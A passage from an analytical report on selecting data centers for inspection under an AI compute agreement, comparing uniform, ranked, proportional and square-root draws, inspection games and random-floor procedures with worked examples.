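States may also care how many compliant sites are inspected. In *Fair Profiling*, Staddon agreed that, for police stops, stopping only the group with the highest prior probability of guilt is most efficient. But he recommended setting the rates so that the same number of innocent people are stopped in every group, which he described as close to maximally efficient. In the running example, that rule would detect 34.5%, twice the uniform figure but well short of 48%. The detection lost by equalizing burdens therefore depends heavily on the size of the groups.

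### Press's square-root rule

The square-root draw comes from a different problem. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asked how a government should search for one wrongdoer in a large population when it knows each person's probability of guilt. He had airport security in mind, where travelers pass one checkpoint after another and nobody records who has already been cleared. Statisticians call this sampling with replacement and without memory. Press judged each selection rule by the average number of searches needed to find the wrongdoer.

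In the running example, the inspectorate would draw one site at a time and could draw the same site twice in a row. If a site has a 5% chance of being picked on each draw, inspectors need 20 draws on average to reach it. Assuming for now that inspectors always recognize a violation when they visit, the average number of draws needed to find it is the average for a site in each group, weighted by the probability that the violation is in that group.

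| Location of the violation | Probability | Uniform | Proportional to risk | Square root of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged site | 50% | 100 looks | 20 | 39 |
| Middle site | 30% | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Unflagged site | 20% | 100 | 300 | 151 |
| Average | | 100 | 100 | 75.7 |

Drawing sites in proportion to risk is, on average, no faster than ignoring the risk scores. It reaches a flagged site five times sooner but an unflagged one three times later, and these effects cancel exactly, whatever the probabilities. A site with probability p takes an average of 1/p looks to reach, so it contributes p × 1/p, or 1, to the overall average, and 100 sites always contribute 100. As Press explained, screeners who follow the proportional rule waste effort by repeatedly screening the same high-probability people after they have turned out to be innocent.

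The search is fastest when a site's chance of coming up on each draw, r, is proportional to the square root of its risk, p. Each site contributes p/r to the average number of draws, and a small increase in r reduces that contribution at a rate of p/r². If this rate were higher at one site than at another, the inspectorate could speed up the search by shifting some chance to the first site from the second. The fastest search therefore has the same p/r² at every site, which gives the square-root rule. Scientific American's *Face Value* applied the rule to travelers, where someone nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist would face three times as many screenings. In the running example, a flagged site is fifteen times as risky as an unflagged one and would receive 3.9 times as many visits.

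All of these rules are slower than a search that never repeats a site. Inspectors who worked down the ranked list and crossed off each site would need about 24.5 inspections on average. Going through the list in random order without repeats would take 50.5, which is still fewer than the best possible weighting needs when inspectors keep no record of the sites they have visited.

If inspections are imperfect, with an 80% find rate at every site, the memoryless averages rise by a factor of 1.25, to 125, 125 and 94.6 looks. For find rates that differ between sites, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) showed in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* that the fastest memoryless search weights each site by the square root of the ratio of p to its find rate. A site where guards obstruct the inspectors should therefore receive more visits, because each visit is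 less likely to find anything.

If two sites are equally likely to hold the violation, maximizing expected detection over a single year instead favors the one with the higher find rate. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of holding the violation, but the find rate is 80% at the first and 40% at the second. A visit to the first site then adds twice as much to the year's expected detection, but the fastest memoryless search would visit the second site about 1.4 times as often as the first.

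### How many chances inspectors get

Some accounts of Press's result leave out its assumptions. UT Austin's notice *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) reported his claim that racial profiling does no better than uniform random sampling at helping to catch terrorists. The moral case against racial profiling doesn't depend on this claim, which the mathematics supports only for a search that can go on indefinitely and is judged by its average length.

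Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that an airport checkpoint doesn't get repeated chances to catch a bomber, who needs to board only one plane. The relevant measure is then the probability that the bomber escapes that one check, and ranked selection minimizes it. In Meng's example, staff can search 220 of 880 passengers. The bomber escapes 75% of the time under a uniform draw, 33.75% under the square-root rule and 15% under ranked selection, even though the most suspicious passengers each have only a 1% chance of being the bomber.

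Meng also found that Press's formulas can produce selection probabilities above 100% when there are many searches to allocate. The running example is right at the limit, since 20 inspections times 5% is exactly 100%. With 25 inspections, proportional weighting would give each flagged site a selection probability of 125%. The inspectorate would have to cap those sites at 100% and share the remaining 15 visits among the others, raising the middle sites to 30% and the unflagged ones to 10%.

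An AI inspectorate falls between these two cases because it returns every year but can't search forever. Suppose the violation exists at the start and stays where it is, and the inspectorate repeats its chosen rule every year. The first four rows below assume that it ignores its past results, and the last two assume that it uses them. All six use the 80% find rate and treat repeat inspections of the same site as independent.

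| Rule | Found after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no records | 16% | 58% | 83% |
| Ranked, no records | 48% | 74% | 79% |
| Proportional, no records | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Square root, no records | 28% | 74% | 89% |
| Random order, with records | 16% | 80% | 96% |
| Ranked order, with records | 48% | 85% | 97% |

Without records, ranked selection keeps its lead for only a few years. The square-root draw catches up by the fifth year, and even the uniform draw overtakes ranked selection in the ninth, because ranked selection never inspects the unflagged sites, where the violation is in 20% of cases. This agrees with Meng's more general finding that the best selection probabilities approach a uniform draw if memoryless rounds continue long enough. He considered this only a limited defense of uniform sampling, since an imminent threat allows just one round.

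### What records change

Press chose memoryless search partly for political reasons. He called it "democratic" and ranked search "authoritarian", because ranked search would require a government to list its citizens and summon them one by one. Hoogstrate and Klaassen kept the labels but separated two practical questions, whether searchers can put the candidates in order and whether they can remember whom they have checked. For example, a customs officer can rank a ship's containers only if they can all be unloaded onto the dock before he decides which to inspect.

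An inspectorate can do both, because it has the states' declarations and its own records of where it has been. The assumption behind the square-root rule therefore largely does not apply to it.

A formula in Hoogstrate and Klaassen's paper shows how to use those files. After m inspections that found nothing, the value of another visit to a site is proportional to p × (1 − f)ᵐ × f, and the next visit should go where this is highest. In the running example, one clean inspection multiplies a flagged site's 5% by the 20% chance of a miss, giving 1%, so the site now ranks level with an unvisited middle site. In the second year, the inspectorate can divide its visits between the flagged sites and the remaining middle ones in any proportion without changing expected detection. By the third year, it has moved on to unflagged sites.

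After five years, this search has found the violation in 85% of cases, compared with 74% for the best memoryless rule. An inspectorate that has no risk scores and visits every site once in random order reaches 80%. Remembering past visits therefore raises detection more than weighting the draw does over five years. An inspectorate has no past visits to use over a single year, so any gain comes from the weights.

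These figures for repeat visits are somewhat optimistic. If inspectors missed chips hidden behind a false wall, they will probably miss them again next year. In the extreme case where a second visit always repeats the first result, no rule can find more than 80% of violations, and inspectors should return to a site only with a new method or new information.

### When a violation can begin after a visit

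Hoogstrate and Klaassen assumed that the probabilities stay constant during the search. This holds in one of their examples, where police take DNA samples in a village to find a murderer, because the murderer's identity is fixed. It may not hold for data centers, since one that is compliant when inspectors visit in March can begin a prohibited training run in June.

A clean inspection therefore loses value with time. At a flagged site, it lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to about 1%. If there is a 3% chance that a new violation begins there during the following year, the probability is back to about 4% by the next draw. The inspectorate still has the record of its visit, but the record is now only weak evidence of the site's current state, so the inspectorate is close to the memoryless searcher that Press described.

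The best weighting for the draw then depends on how long a violation lasts. If operators could complete a prohibited run within months and leave no trace, each year's inspections would give one separate chance of detection, as at Meng's checkpoint. Ranked selection would again be best, with expected detection of 48%, as long as the violator did not react.

A stock of undeclared chips, by contrast, may remain in place for years and do more harm the longer the chips run, so the inspectorate has reason to minimize the average time before inspectors arrive. With annual draws and the three groups' usual probabilities, inspectors take an average of 5 rounds to reach a new violation under the uniform and proportional draws and 3.8 under the square-root draw. These figures are Press's numbers of looks divided by 20 visits a year. Repeated ranked selection has no finite average, because inspectors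 would never visit an unflagged site with a violation while the scores stayed the same.

Records still help a little here, because the inspectorate can use them to space its visits. If it inspected every site exactly once every five annual rounds, a new violation would go about 3 rounds on average before an inspection, compared with 5 under a uniform draw that ignored the dates of past visits. However, an operator who had just been inspected would know that no inspection was due for the next four years.

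The one-year measure seems more relevant to an agreement mainly concerned with large training runs, since finding the site after the run has finished may be too late. The square-root rule is a better guide for violations that persist, and it remains useful for those even if the inspectorate has perfect files.

### If the scores are wrong

This section has so far assumed that the inspectorate's probabilities are correct. Scientific American called accurate probabilities "a tall order" for airport screening, and they are even harder to estimate for AI data centers, which have no history of known violations. Unlike the two weighted draws, ranked selection uses only the order of the scores. An inspectorate that believes a flagged site is fifteen times as risky as an unflagged one will still visit the right sites if the true figure is four.

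Rearranging the formula shows the effect of weighting even when sites are ranked in the wrong order. With 100 sites and 20 inspections, expected detection equals 16% plus the find rate times the sum, over all sites, of (p − 1%) × (q − 20%), where p is a site's true probability, q is its selection probability, and 1% and 20% are the averages. Weighting raises expected detection when riskier sites tend to have a higher chance of inspection, and lowers it when the ranking is wrong enough to reverse that pattern.

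If the scores carry no information, every site has a true probability of 1% and all the terms are zero, so every rule, including ranked selection and a uniform draw, detects 16% of violations. But the inspectorate would believe it was detecting 48%, and might advise governments to rely on an agreement under which inspections were catching one violation in six.

Ranked selection does worse than a uniform draw only if riskier facilities get lower scores or the violator reacts to the scores. The first could happen if intelligence services watched military laboratories closely and ordinary cloud providers hardly at all, so that most tips concerned the places where violations are rarest. Suppose the flagged group really has a 2% chance of holding the violation, the middle group 30% and the unflagged group 68%. Ranked selection would then have a 9.6% chance of detecting it, the proportional draw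 10%, the square-root draw 13.6% and the uniform draw still 16%.

Ranking loses 6.4 points if the scores are misleading, much less than the 32 points it gains if they are right. If these were the only two possibilities, an inspectorate should prefer ranked selection to a uniform draw when it thinks the scores have more than a one-in-six chance of being right. That threshold is low, but an opponent that studies the inspectorate's behavior may be able to change the chance that the scores are misleading.

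Evidence from real inspections suggests that a threefold gain, from 16% to 48%, would be unusually large. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (Lane, Gao and colleagues, 2017) used data collected over about two months in 2015 from a flight arriving in Sydney. Officers screened all 3,361 passengers, so the data include violations that a selective search would have missed. About 6.5% of passengers had undeclared items, such as fruit or meat, that could carry pests or disease.

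Lane and colleagues trained statistical models on part of the data, ranked the remaining passengers by predicted risk and counted the violators among those ranked highest. They compared the results with officers' usual way of choosing passengers, which an earlier survey had found to be 1.3 times as efficient as random selection. The best models were up to 50% more efficient than the officers, or about twice as efficient as random selection. The comparison assumes that the officers would have had the same advantage over random selection on this flight as in the survey.

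Targeting would raise expected detection in the running example from 16% to about 21% at the officers' ratio and about 31% at the models' best ratio. But the models learned from more than 200 known violators, most of them presumably ordinary travelers who had made little effort to deceive anyone. An AI inspectorate would start with no known violators, so for its first years it is safer to assume a gain closer to the officers', unless its signals are as strong as a tip from a well-placed informant.

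## How a violator learns the pattern and responds

In the running example, ranked selection has a 48% chance of detecting a violation if the violator ignores the inspectors, and no chance if the violator moves it to an unflagged site. An adaptive violator places the violation where inspection is least likely or the gain is highest, so it needs at least a rough idea of how the inspectorate chooses sites. A government that has declared the sites can usually get that idea without spying.

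### How the pattern leaks

The inspectorate may disclose its selection rule. Governments that admit foreign inspectors will want to know how the inspectorate chooses sites, if only to check that a rival has not steered inspections toward their most sensitive facilities. A treaty may require the inspectorate to tell them.

A government can also estimate its own scores. It knows which of its data centers do military work, can read their power meters, and has the inspectors' past reports of missing chips. Of the main signals, only tips are likely to be hidden from it. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, gave attackers a similar advantage in a model of airport screening they developed while working with the US Transportation Security Administration. Screeners in the model know only how likely they are to face each type of attacker. Attackers know their own type,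 observe how screening differs between categories of passenger, and pose as the most favorable category open to them. Disguise is easier for a government with 100 data centers, which can move chips to one that looks harmless, than for a traveler, who can't easily acquire ten years of frequent-flyer history.

A violator learns the most about the selection pattern from the visits. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes remote surveillance, which an operator may not notice, from on-site inspections, which the operator can observe and take into account before deciding whether to cheat. If one state has declared all 100 sites, its officials will have a complete list of the 20 visits by the end of the year.

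Suppose the inspectorate claims to use a uniform draw but actually uses ranked selection, so it visits none of the 60 unflagged sites. Under a uniform draw, the chance of this is the number of ways to choose 20 sites from the other 40, divided by the number of ways to choose 20 from all 100, which is about 2.6 in 10 billion. An official who started the year 99.9% sure that the draw was uniform, with ranked selection as the only alternative, should end it putting the odds at almost 4 million to 1 in favor of ranked selection.

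The official has to guess the 60 sites in advance, from military links and the other visible signals. Inspectors leave 80 sites unvisited every year under any rule, so anyone who picks the 60 afterward can always find a group that inspectors seem to have avoided. Comparing two years of visits avoids this problem and requires no knowledge of the scores. Under a uniform draw, an average of four of the 20 sites inspected in one year are inspected again the next. Under ranked selection with unchanged scores, all ten flagged sites are inspected again, along with about three of the middle ones. A uniform draw would produce ten or more repeats only about once in 1,500 times.

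An independent operator with a single site learns much more slowly. Even under a uniform draw, a site has an 80% chance of going unvisited for one year, 33% for five years and 11% for ten. A company with ten unflagged sites learns faster, because a uniform draw has only a 9.5% chance of missing all ten in one year. Operators could also pool their records through a trade association, and would then know nearly as much as a government.

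### Detection at the least-visited site

At the site each rule is least likely to select, the chance of detecting a violation (the selection probability times the find rate) is 16% for the uniform draw, 10.6% for the square-root draw, 5.3% for the proportional draw and zero for ranked selection. With 20 visits and an 80% find rate, this minimum can't exceed 16% under any rule, because raising one site's selection probability above 20% pushes another's below 20%.

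If only some violators adapt, a rule's overall chance of detection lies between its expected detection and its lowest-site detection.

| Rule | Half of violators adapt | Three quarters adapt | All adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Ranked selection | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| Draw proportional to risk | 25.6% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Draw by square root of risk | 19.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% |

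Ranked selection detects 48% of the violations by violators who do not adapt and none of the others. Its overall detection rate falls below the proportional draw's once about 29% of violators adapt, and below the uniform draw's 16% once more than two thirds do. The proportional draw is then the best of the four methods until about 74% of violators adapt, when the uniform draw overtakes it. The square-root draw is never the best. An inspectorate that is unsure how many violators adapt therefore has good reason to prefer the proportional draw to ranked selection, since the proportional draw's detection rate is only about 2 percentage points lower if none of them do.

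Nobody has measured what share of violators at AI data centers would adapt to inspection patterns. A firm that keeps a few unregistered chips to avoid paperwork probably has neither the means nor the motive to study those patterns. A government planning a prohibited training run has a record of past inspections and people to analyze it, and it would be rash to assume that fewer than two thirds of such governments would adapt.

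A government that adapts may still not be able to use every site. If the run needs more chips than any unflagged site can hold, the least-visited site it can use is a middle one. Detection there is 27% under ranked selection and 16% under a uniform draw, so ranking would still do better. The inspectorate should therefore work out which violations each site could physically host before it worries about leaving that site uninspected.

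A violator can also change the scores instead of moving. Under ranked selection, a government that plans to cheat at a middle site can create false power anomalies at ten others so that they rank above the violating site. Inspectors would then use all 20 visits on these decoys and the ten flagged sites, and the violating site's chance of inspection would fall from one third to zero. The decoys would have no effect in a uniform draw.

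### Why neither side has a fixed best choice

An inspectorate that realizes violators have moved to unflagged sites will want to send its inspectors there. If it does, the flagged sites become safer for violators, who move back. Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which one player has to follow a rule but would gain by breaking it, and the other has limited means of checking.

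*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a simple version with one individual and one inspector. The individual gains 2 from a violation if the inspector doesn't inspect, loses 1 if the inspector does, and gets nothing for complying. The inspector loses 2 from a missed violation, gains 1 from catching one, and loses 1 by inspecting someone who has complied. If the inspector always inspects, the individual complies. But then the inspector would do better not to inspect. The individual would then violate, and the inspector would want to inspect again.

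The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to act at random. With these payoffs, the inspector inspects two thirds of the time and the individual violates a quarter of the time. At those rates, neither can do better by switching, because the individual expects zero from either violating or complying, and the inspector expects to lose 0.5 with or without an inspection.

Violations continue in this equilibrium because the inspector would stop inspecting if they ended. Raising the penalty does not reduce them. If the individual lost 3 instead of 1 when caught, and the inspector's payoffs stayed the same, the inspection rate would fall from two thirds to two fifths, but the individual would still violate a quarter of the time. Kolokoltsov and colleagues recount that Tsebelis made this argument about criminal justice. In his model, a harsher penalty changes how often the authorities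 enforce the law but does not change the crime rate.

### What an inspectorate gains by committing

In 1966, Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing the inspection probabilities and committing to them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended the result to violators who may cheat several times for different rewards. Von Stengel imagined the inspector deciding whether to inspect in each period by using a "roulette wheel" or another device whose probabilities the other side can verify.

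Suppose inspectors can visit a site only once over two half-year periods, and the visit is certain to find any violation in progress. The operator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one. The inspectorate loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, since even a detected violation breaks the agreement. The operator knows whether the inspectors have already come.

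Without commitment, the inspectorate uses its visit in the first half with probability one sixth and otherwise saves it for the second. The operator violates in the first half with probability two thirds, and the inspectorate's expected loss is also two thirds. If the inspectorate publicly commits to the same one-sixth probability, the operator complies in the first half and violates in the second only if the inspectorate has already used its visit. The inspectorate's expected loss falls to one sixth, with the same number of inspections at the same times.

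At exactly one sixth, the operator's expected gain is one sixth whether or not it violates in the first half. The inspectorate can break the tie by committing to a slightly higher probability. Its advantage comes from giving up the option of staying away when it expects compliance. That option is tempting in practice because, as *Inspector Leadership* (1996) points out, inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. After ten years of clean reports, a finance ministry may well question whether to keep funding inspections.

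Commitment has this effect only if the inspectorate prefers compliance to catching a violator. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' simple game, the inspector profits from each violator caught and prefers that the individual cheat. An AI inspectorate could develop the same preference if governments judged it by the number of violations it uncovered.

In von Stengel's model, the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and visits remain, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The inspectorate therefore does not need to know how many violations it has already missed. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, applied the same principle to inspections that can raise false alarms, and found that telling the other side the procedures still leads it to comply under reasonable assumptions.

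The two-period example also shows a weakness of fixed quotas, which is that an operator who can count visits knows when the inspectorate has none left. If a treaty allows 20 inspections a year and inspectors have used them all by October, a violator can start a short training run in November without fear of a routine visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomizing device, instead of a fixed number. If each of the 100 sites had an independent 20% chance of a visit, the annual total would still average 20 but would typically vary by about four in either direction. The inspectorate would need spare staff for busy years, but this seems worthwhile to keep inspections late in the year unpredictable.

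### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

Committing to an inspection probability can deter only those who hear of it, which is a reason to publish it. The argument for secrecy is that violators can't exploit a rule they don't know. Secrecy helps under ranked selection, but violators may soon learn the rule. If no violator knows it in the first year and all adapt afterward, ranked selection detects 48% of violations in the first year and none after that. This averages 16% a year over three years, which a uniform draw achieves without secrecy, and less than 10% over five years.

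New scores could restore some uncertainty. But a government that knows its own military links, power use and past discrepancies can predict much of the new ranking too.

Secrecy can also be used to bluff. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) note that some criminologists explain police crackdowns this way, arguing that a brief show of force leads potential offenders to overestimate the risk of detection after the police have left. Eeckhout and colleagues looked for a different explanation because this one requires offenders to be systematically wrong about that risk. A bluff might work on a motorist who passes a checkpoint twice a year, but it is unlikely to work on a government that can estimate the inspection rate from the visit records of 100 sites.

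A published rule also lets governments check whether the inspectorate follows it, using the same inference that would expose a secret rule. If the inspectorate promises a uniform draw but visits none of the 60 unflagged sites, governments will notice within a year. A smaller departure takes longer to detect. For example, a square-root draw leads to about eight visits a year to those sites, instead of the 12 expected under a uniform draw. A uniform draw would produce eight or fewer about 4% of the time, so one such year would be suspicious but not conclusive.

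The inspectorate should keep the scores of individual sites secret. Suppose a site's published selection probability jumped from 7% to 100% when its contracts, power use and chip register had not changed. The operator would conclude that someone had informed on it, and would have time to remove the evidence and look for the informant. For the same reason, the inspectorate should not name the sites it has selected until shortly before inspectors arrive.

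Deciding whether to publish the weight given to each signal is harder, because publication would show operators which signals to suppress. Military links are easy to hide, so the inspectorate would detect fewer violations if it published their weight. By contrast, an operator can improve its score on past discrepancies only by accounting for more of its chips, which the inspectorate wants anyway.

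A reasonable compromise is to publish how the draw works, the general types of evidence that affect it, and the lowest selection probability for any declared site, but keep the exact weights and scores secret. If governments can verify that no site's probability is below 10%, for example, a violator gains little by learning which sites are unflagged, because the chance of detection is at least 8% even at those sites.

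### When some sites are worth more to the violator

Judging an inspection plan by its lowest chance of detection at any site assumes that every site is equally useful to a violator. If a flagged site has ten times the computing power of an unflagged one, a violator may accept a higher chance of detection there. The inspectorate then needs to consider the violator's expected gain at each site as well as the chance of detection.

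Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, developed a fast method for this called ORIGAMI. They studied problems such as assigning air marshals to flights, in which an attacker can watch the defenders before choosing a target. They describe a fixed policy as a liability against such an attacker and a credible random policy as an advantage. ORIGAMI assumes that the attacker knows how likely each target is to be protected, so its solution does not depend on keeping those probabilities secret.

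Suppose a successful violation is worth 10 at a flagged site, 4 at a middle site and 1 at an unflagged site, and that a violator gains nothing if caught. With an 80% find rate, the expected payoff at a site is its value multiplied by (1 − 0.8q), where q is the site's selection probability. ORIGAMI starts with the most valuable sites and works downward:

1. With no inspections, the violator would choose a flagged site and expect 10. The inspectorate raises the selection probability of all ten flagged sites until the payoff there falls to 4, the value of a middle site. This takes a probability of 75% at each site and uses 7.5 visits.
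2. The violator is now indifferent between flagged and middle sites. The inspectorate spends the remaining 12.5 visits on both groups, adding probability in the proportions that keep their payoffs equal.
3. It would add the unflagged sites if the payoff in the other two groups fell to 1, but the visits run out first. It would also have to stop if a site's selection probability reached 100%, since further visits there could not lower the payoff.

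The final selection probabilities are about 90% for flagged sites, 37% for middle sites and zero for unflagged sites. The violator's best payoff is 2.82, which it can get at either a flagged or a middle site. Moving a visit from one of these two groups to the other would make the group that lost it more attractive to the violator.

| Rule | Violator's best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
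| Uniform draw | Flagged site | 8.40 |
| Draw by square root of risk | Flagged site | 5.89 |
| Draw proportional to risk | Middle site | 3.36 |
| Ranked selection | Middle site | 2.93 |
| ORIGAMI | Flagged or middle site | 2.82 |

The uniform draw has the best lowest-site detection of these rules, but here it gives the violator the highest payoff. Ranked selection never visits an unflagged site, yet it does almost as well as ORIGAMI because the flagged sites are also the most valuable in this example. If all 100 sites were worth the same, ORIGAMI would select each with 20% probability, just as the uniform draw does.

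The inspectorate can safely leave an unflagged site uninspected only while the site's value is below 2.82, so the result depends on the inspectorate's estimates. If unflagged sites were also worth 4, because operators had learned to combine several small data centers for one training run, ORIGAMI would give them a selection probability of about 13% and lower that of the flagged sites to 80%. The violator's best payoff would then be 3.57. If the inspectorate still believed the old values, it would leave the unflagged sites uninspected, and the violator could gain 4 there with no risk of detection in the routine draw.

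ORIGAMI needs little computing power because it works with one probability per site. There are more than 500 billion billion ways to choose 20 sites from 100, and an ordinary game-theoretic model would have to consider each of them. Kiekintveld and colleagues showed that some lottery over these combinations can always produce the required probabilities, as long as inspectors can visit any combination of sites. Travel constraints may prevent this. If each trip can cover only sites A and B or sites B and C, a team can't give A and C a 50% chance each without visiting B every time.

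### When the chance of detection deters

With a payoff of 2.82 and nothing to lose, the violator in this example will always cheat somewhere. Deterrence requires a penalty large enough to make compliance the better choice. From the general inspection game in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' paper, the selection probability at which a violator is indifferent between cheating and complying is:

q = gain ÷ (find rate × (gain + loss))

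The gain is what a violator gets if its violation goes undetected, and the loss is what it suffers if inspectors catch it. If one government controls all 100 sites, the gains are 10, 4 and 1 as before, and the loss is 13 at every site, then deterring violations everywhere requires a selection probability of at least 54% at flagged sites, 29% at middle sites and 9% at unflagged sites. This takes 19.6 visits a year, just within the 20 available. If the loss were only 4, deterrence at every site would take about 43 visits a year, more than twice as many.

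ORIGAMI gave the unflagged sites no inspections because lowering the government's best payoff from cheating to 2.82 did not require visits to sites worth only 1. The aim here is to leave no gain from cheating, so the unflagged sites need some inspections. Without them, the government could still gain a little by cheating there once a penalty has made the more valuable sites unattractive.

### One government or many operators

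The calculation is different if each site belongs to an independent operator who decides alone whether to cheat. Suppose every operator would gain 1 from an undetected violation and lose 4 if caught. Deterring an operator then requires an inspection probability of 1 ÷ (0.8 × 5), or 25%. A uniform draw gives every site a 20% chance of inspection, so an operator still expects to gain 0.2 by cheating. If all 100 operators make this calculation, they all cheat, and inspectors find 16 violations and miss 84.

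The inspectorate could instead choose 80 sites at random, announce that each has a 25% chance of inspection, and tell the other 20 that they will have no routine visits. This uses the same 20 inspections. The operators of the 80 sites comply if the inspectorate sets their probability of inspection slightly above the threshold, and the other 20 violate. Violations fall from 100 to 20, although inspectors find none of the remaining 20. A government that judged the new policy by the number of violations detected would conclude that it had failed.

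Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the problem of deterring speeding drivers to analyze school examinations. He concluded that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find the desired action difficult. For students who struggle to learn, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover, since they might otherwise not study at all.

Eeckhout and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about policing. In their example, half of 100 citizens never commit crimes, and the other half commit them unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two types apart. If they check at random, all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. If they announce that they will check all 50 brown-eyed citizens and nobody else, only the blue-eyed potential offenders commit crimes, and the crime rate falls from a half to a quarter.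 Eye color works, though it is unrelated to criminality in the example, because it divides the population into groups that people can't move between.

Some police forces announce concentrated enforcement. Eeckhout and colleagues studied radar controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003, when police publicized where and roughly when they would check some roads. The data covered 6.5 million cars and 206,146 speeding tickets. They used the difference in speeding between announced and unannounced controls to estimate that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement would be close to its cost.

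Exempting some sites from inspection is a bad idea if most operators are easier to deter. Suppose 90 of the 100 operators would gain only 0.5 from a violation, the other ten would gain 1, and the inspectorate can't tell which are which. The threshold for the 90 is about 14%, so a uniform draw at 20% deters them and leaves ten violations. Covering 80 sites at 25% and exempting 20 would leave 20 violations, because all the exempt operators would cheat.

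A milder form of concentration works better than both. The inspectorate could choose 55 sites by lot for a 25% chance of inspection and give the other 45 about 14%, again using 20 visits. The only violators would then be the operators with the higher gain in the group of 45, an average of 4.5 operators. This fits Eeckhout and colleagues' proof that the police never need more than two levels of enforcement, the lower of which can be above zero, to minimize crime among people they can't tell apart.

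All these schemes fail against a government that controls every site, because it can put the violation wherever inspections are least likely. If the inspectorate announces 20 exempt sites, the government will use one of them and face no risk. Independent ownership may not solve the problem, since a customer planning a prohibited training run could rent computing time from an exempt operator. The inspectorate should announce unequal coverage only if the violation is tied to a particular operator, such as a failure to register its own chips. For violations that can move between data centers, it should plan as if it faced a single violator who adapts to the inspection pattern.

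### Whether to spread or concentrate effort

An inspectorate must also decide how thoroughly to inspect each party. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, which was motivated by the IAEA's work under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) studied how to divide a fixed amount of effort between two independent parties when inspections can miss violations. They found that the answer depends on how quickly the chance of detection rises with effort.

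If each additional unit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, the inspectorate should split its effort between two sites. Checking a random sample of chips has these diminishing returns. If 5% of a site's registered chips are missing, doubling the sample from 32 to 64 raises the chance of detecting this only from 81% to 96%. An inspectorate that can check 64 chips should therefore check 32 at each site, for an 81% chance of detection at each. Checking all 64 at one site chosen at random would give each site only a 48% chance.

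If each addition to inspection effort raises the chance of detection by more than the last, the inspectorate should concentrate all its effort on one party chosen at random. This may be true of establishing what chips have been computing, which could require specialists in hardware, networks and machine learning to work together. Suppose half a team has a 20% chance of finding a prohibited training run and a full team has an 80% chance. Splitting the team between two parties gives each a 20% chance of detection, while sending the full team to one of them at random gives each a 40% chance. The inspectorate must keep its choice secret until the team arrives, because the other party could otherwise cheat safely. A crackdown, by contrast, deters people only if they know they are in the group it covers.

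Avenhaus and Kilgour also concluded that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can be very inefficient. For example, a treaty might give every state the same number of inspections because that would be easier to negotiate, but a state with 80 declared sites would rarely need the same number as a state with five.

Hohzaki extended their model to many parties with several facilities each, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, and solved it in two stages. The inspectorate first finds the best way to distribute inspectors among each party's facilities for any given budget. It then divides the total budget between the parties based on how much detection each share would produce. An AI agreement with several member states would have the same structure, but with equal national quotas the inspectorate could optimize only within each state.

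## Building a draw that keeps a minimum chance for every site

If an inspectorate chooses some visits by lot and the rest by risk score, a violator can't be sure that any site will escape inspection. EU rules have required risk-based food inspection since 2004, and *Towards an Assessment Framework for Inspection Strategies* (Ayaydın, 2023) examines how to combine it with random visits, a question raised by the Dutch food authority. Risk-based visits catch more violations, but inspectors who rely on them don't learn about the rest of the industry. Ayaydın looked for a published method of finding the best balance and found none, so an AI inspectorate would have to calculate the balance itself.

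### The procedure

1. The inspectorate reserves a few of the year's visits for for-cause inspections.
2. It sets the random floor and works out how many visits that takes. A 10% floor across 100 sites takes ten.
3. It draws that number of sites by lot from the full list of declared sites.
4. It gives the remaining visits to the highest-scoring sites that the lot did not pick.
5. It applies caps, which are upper limits on visits to one site, company or state. If a targeted site exceeds a cap, the next site on the ranked list replaces it. Sites picked by lot stay.
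6. It records why it chose each site, the site's score and selection probability at the time, and what inspectors found.

The reserve should be small, because states may never use it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends the chemical weapons treaty as a model for short-notice searches, because the treaty allows challenge inspections at any facility in a member state, and the state cannot refuse them. But no state has ever requested one. In the running example, reserving two visits and never making them would lower expected detection by about five percentage points, because the remaining targeted visits would miss at least one flagged site in three years out of four. The inspectorate can recover most of that loss by reassigning unused visits to the ranked list late in the year, on an unannounced date.

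A cap on visits per state can push sites below the floor. If a state has 60 declared sites and a cap of five visits a year, its sites have an average selection probability of at most 8.3%, whatever floor the treaty sets. The inspectorate should therefore count only targeted visits toward a cap. States may also want a guarantee that no site is certain to be inspected every year. Capping the selection probability of flagged sites at 90% would move one visit a year to a middle site and lower expected detection by 3.2 points.

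The record should include the results of both random and targeted visits. In work on tax audits, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) found that a model trained only on random audits chose worse targets than one also trained on targeted audits.

### Ten random visits and ten targeted ones

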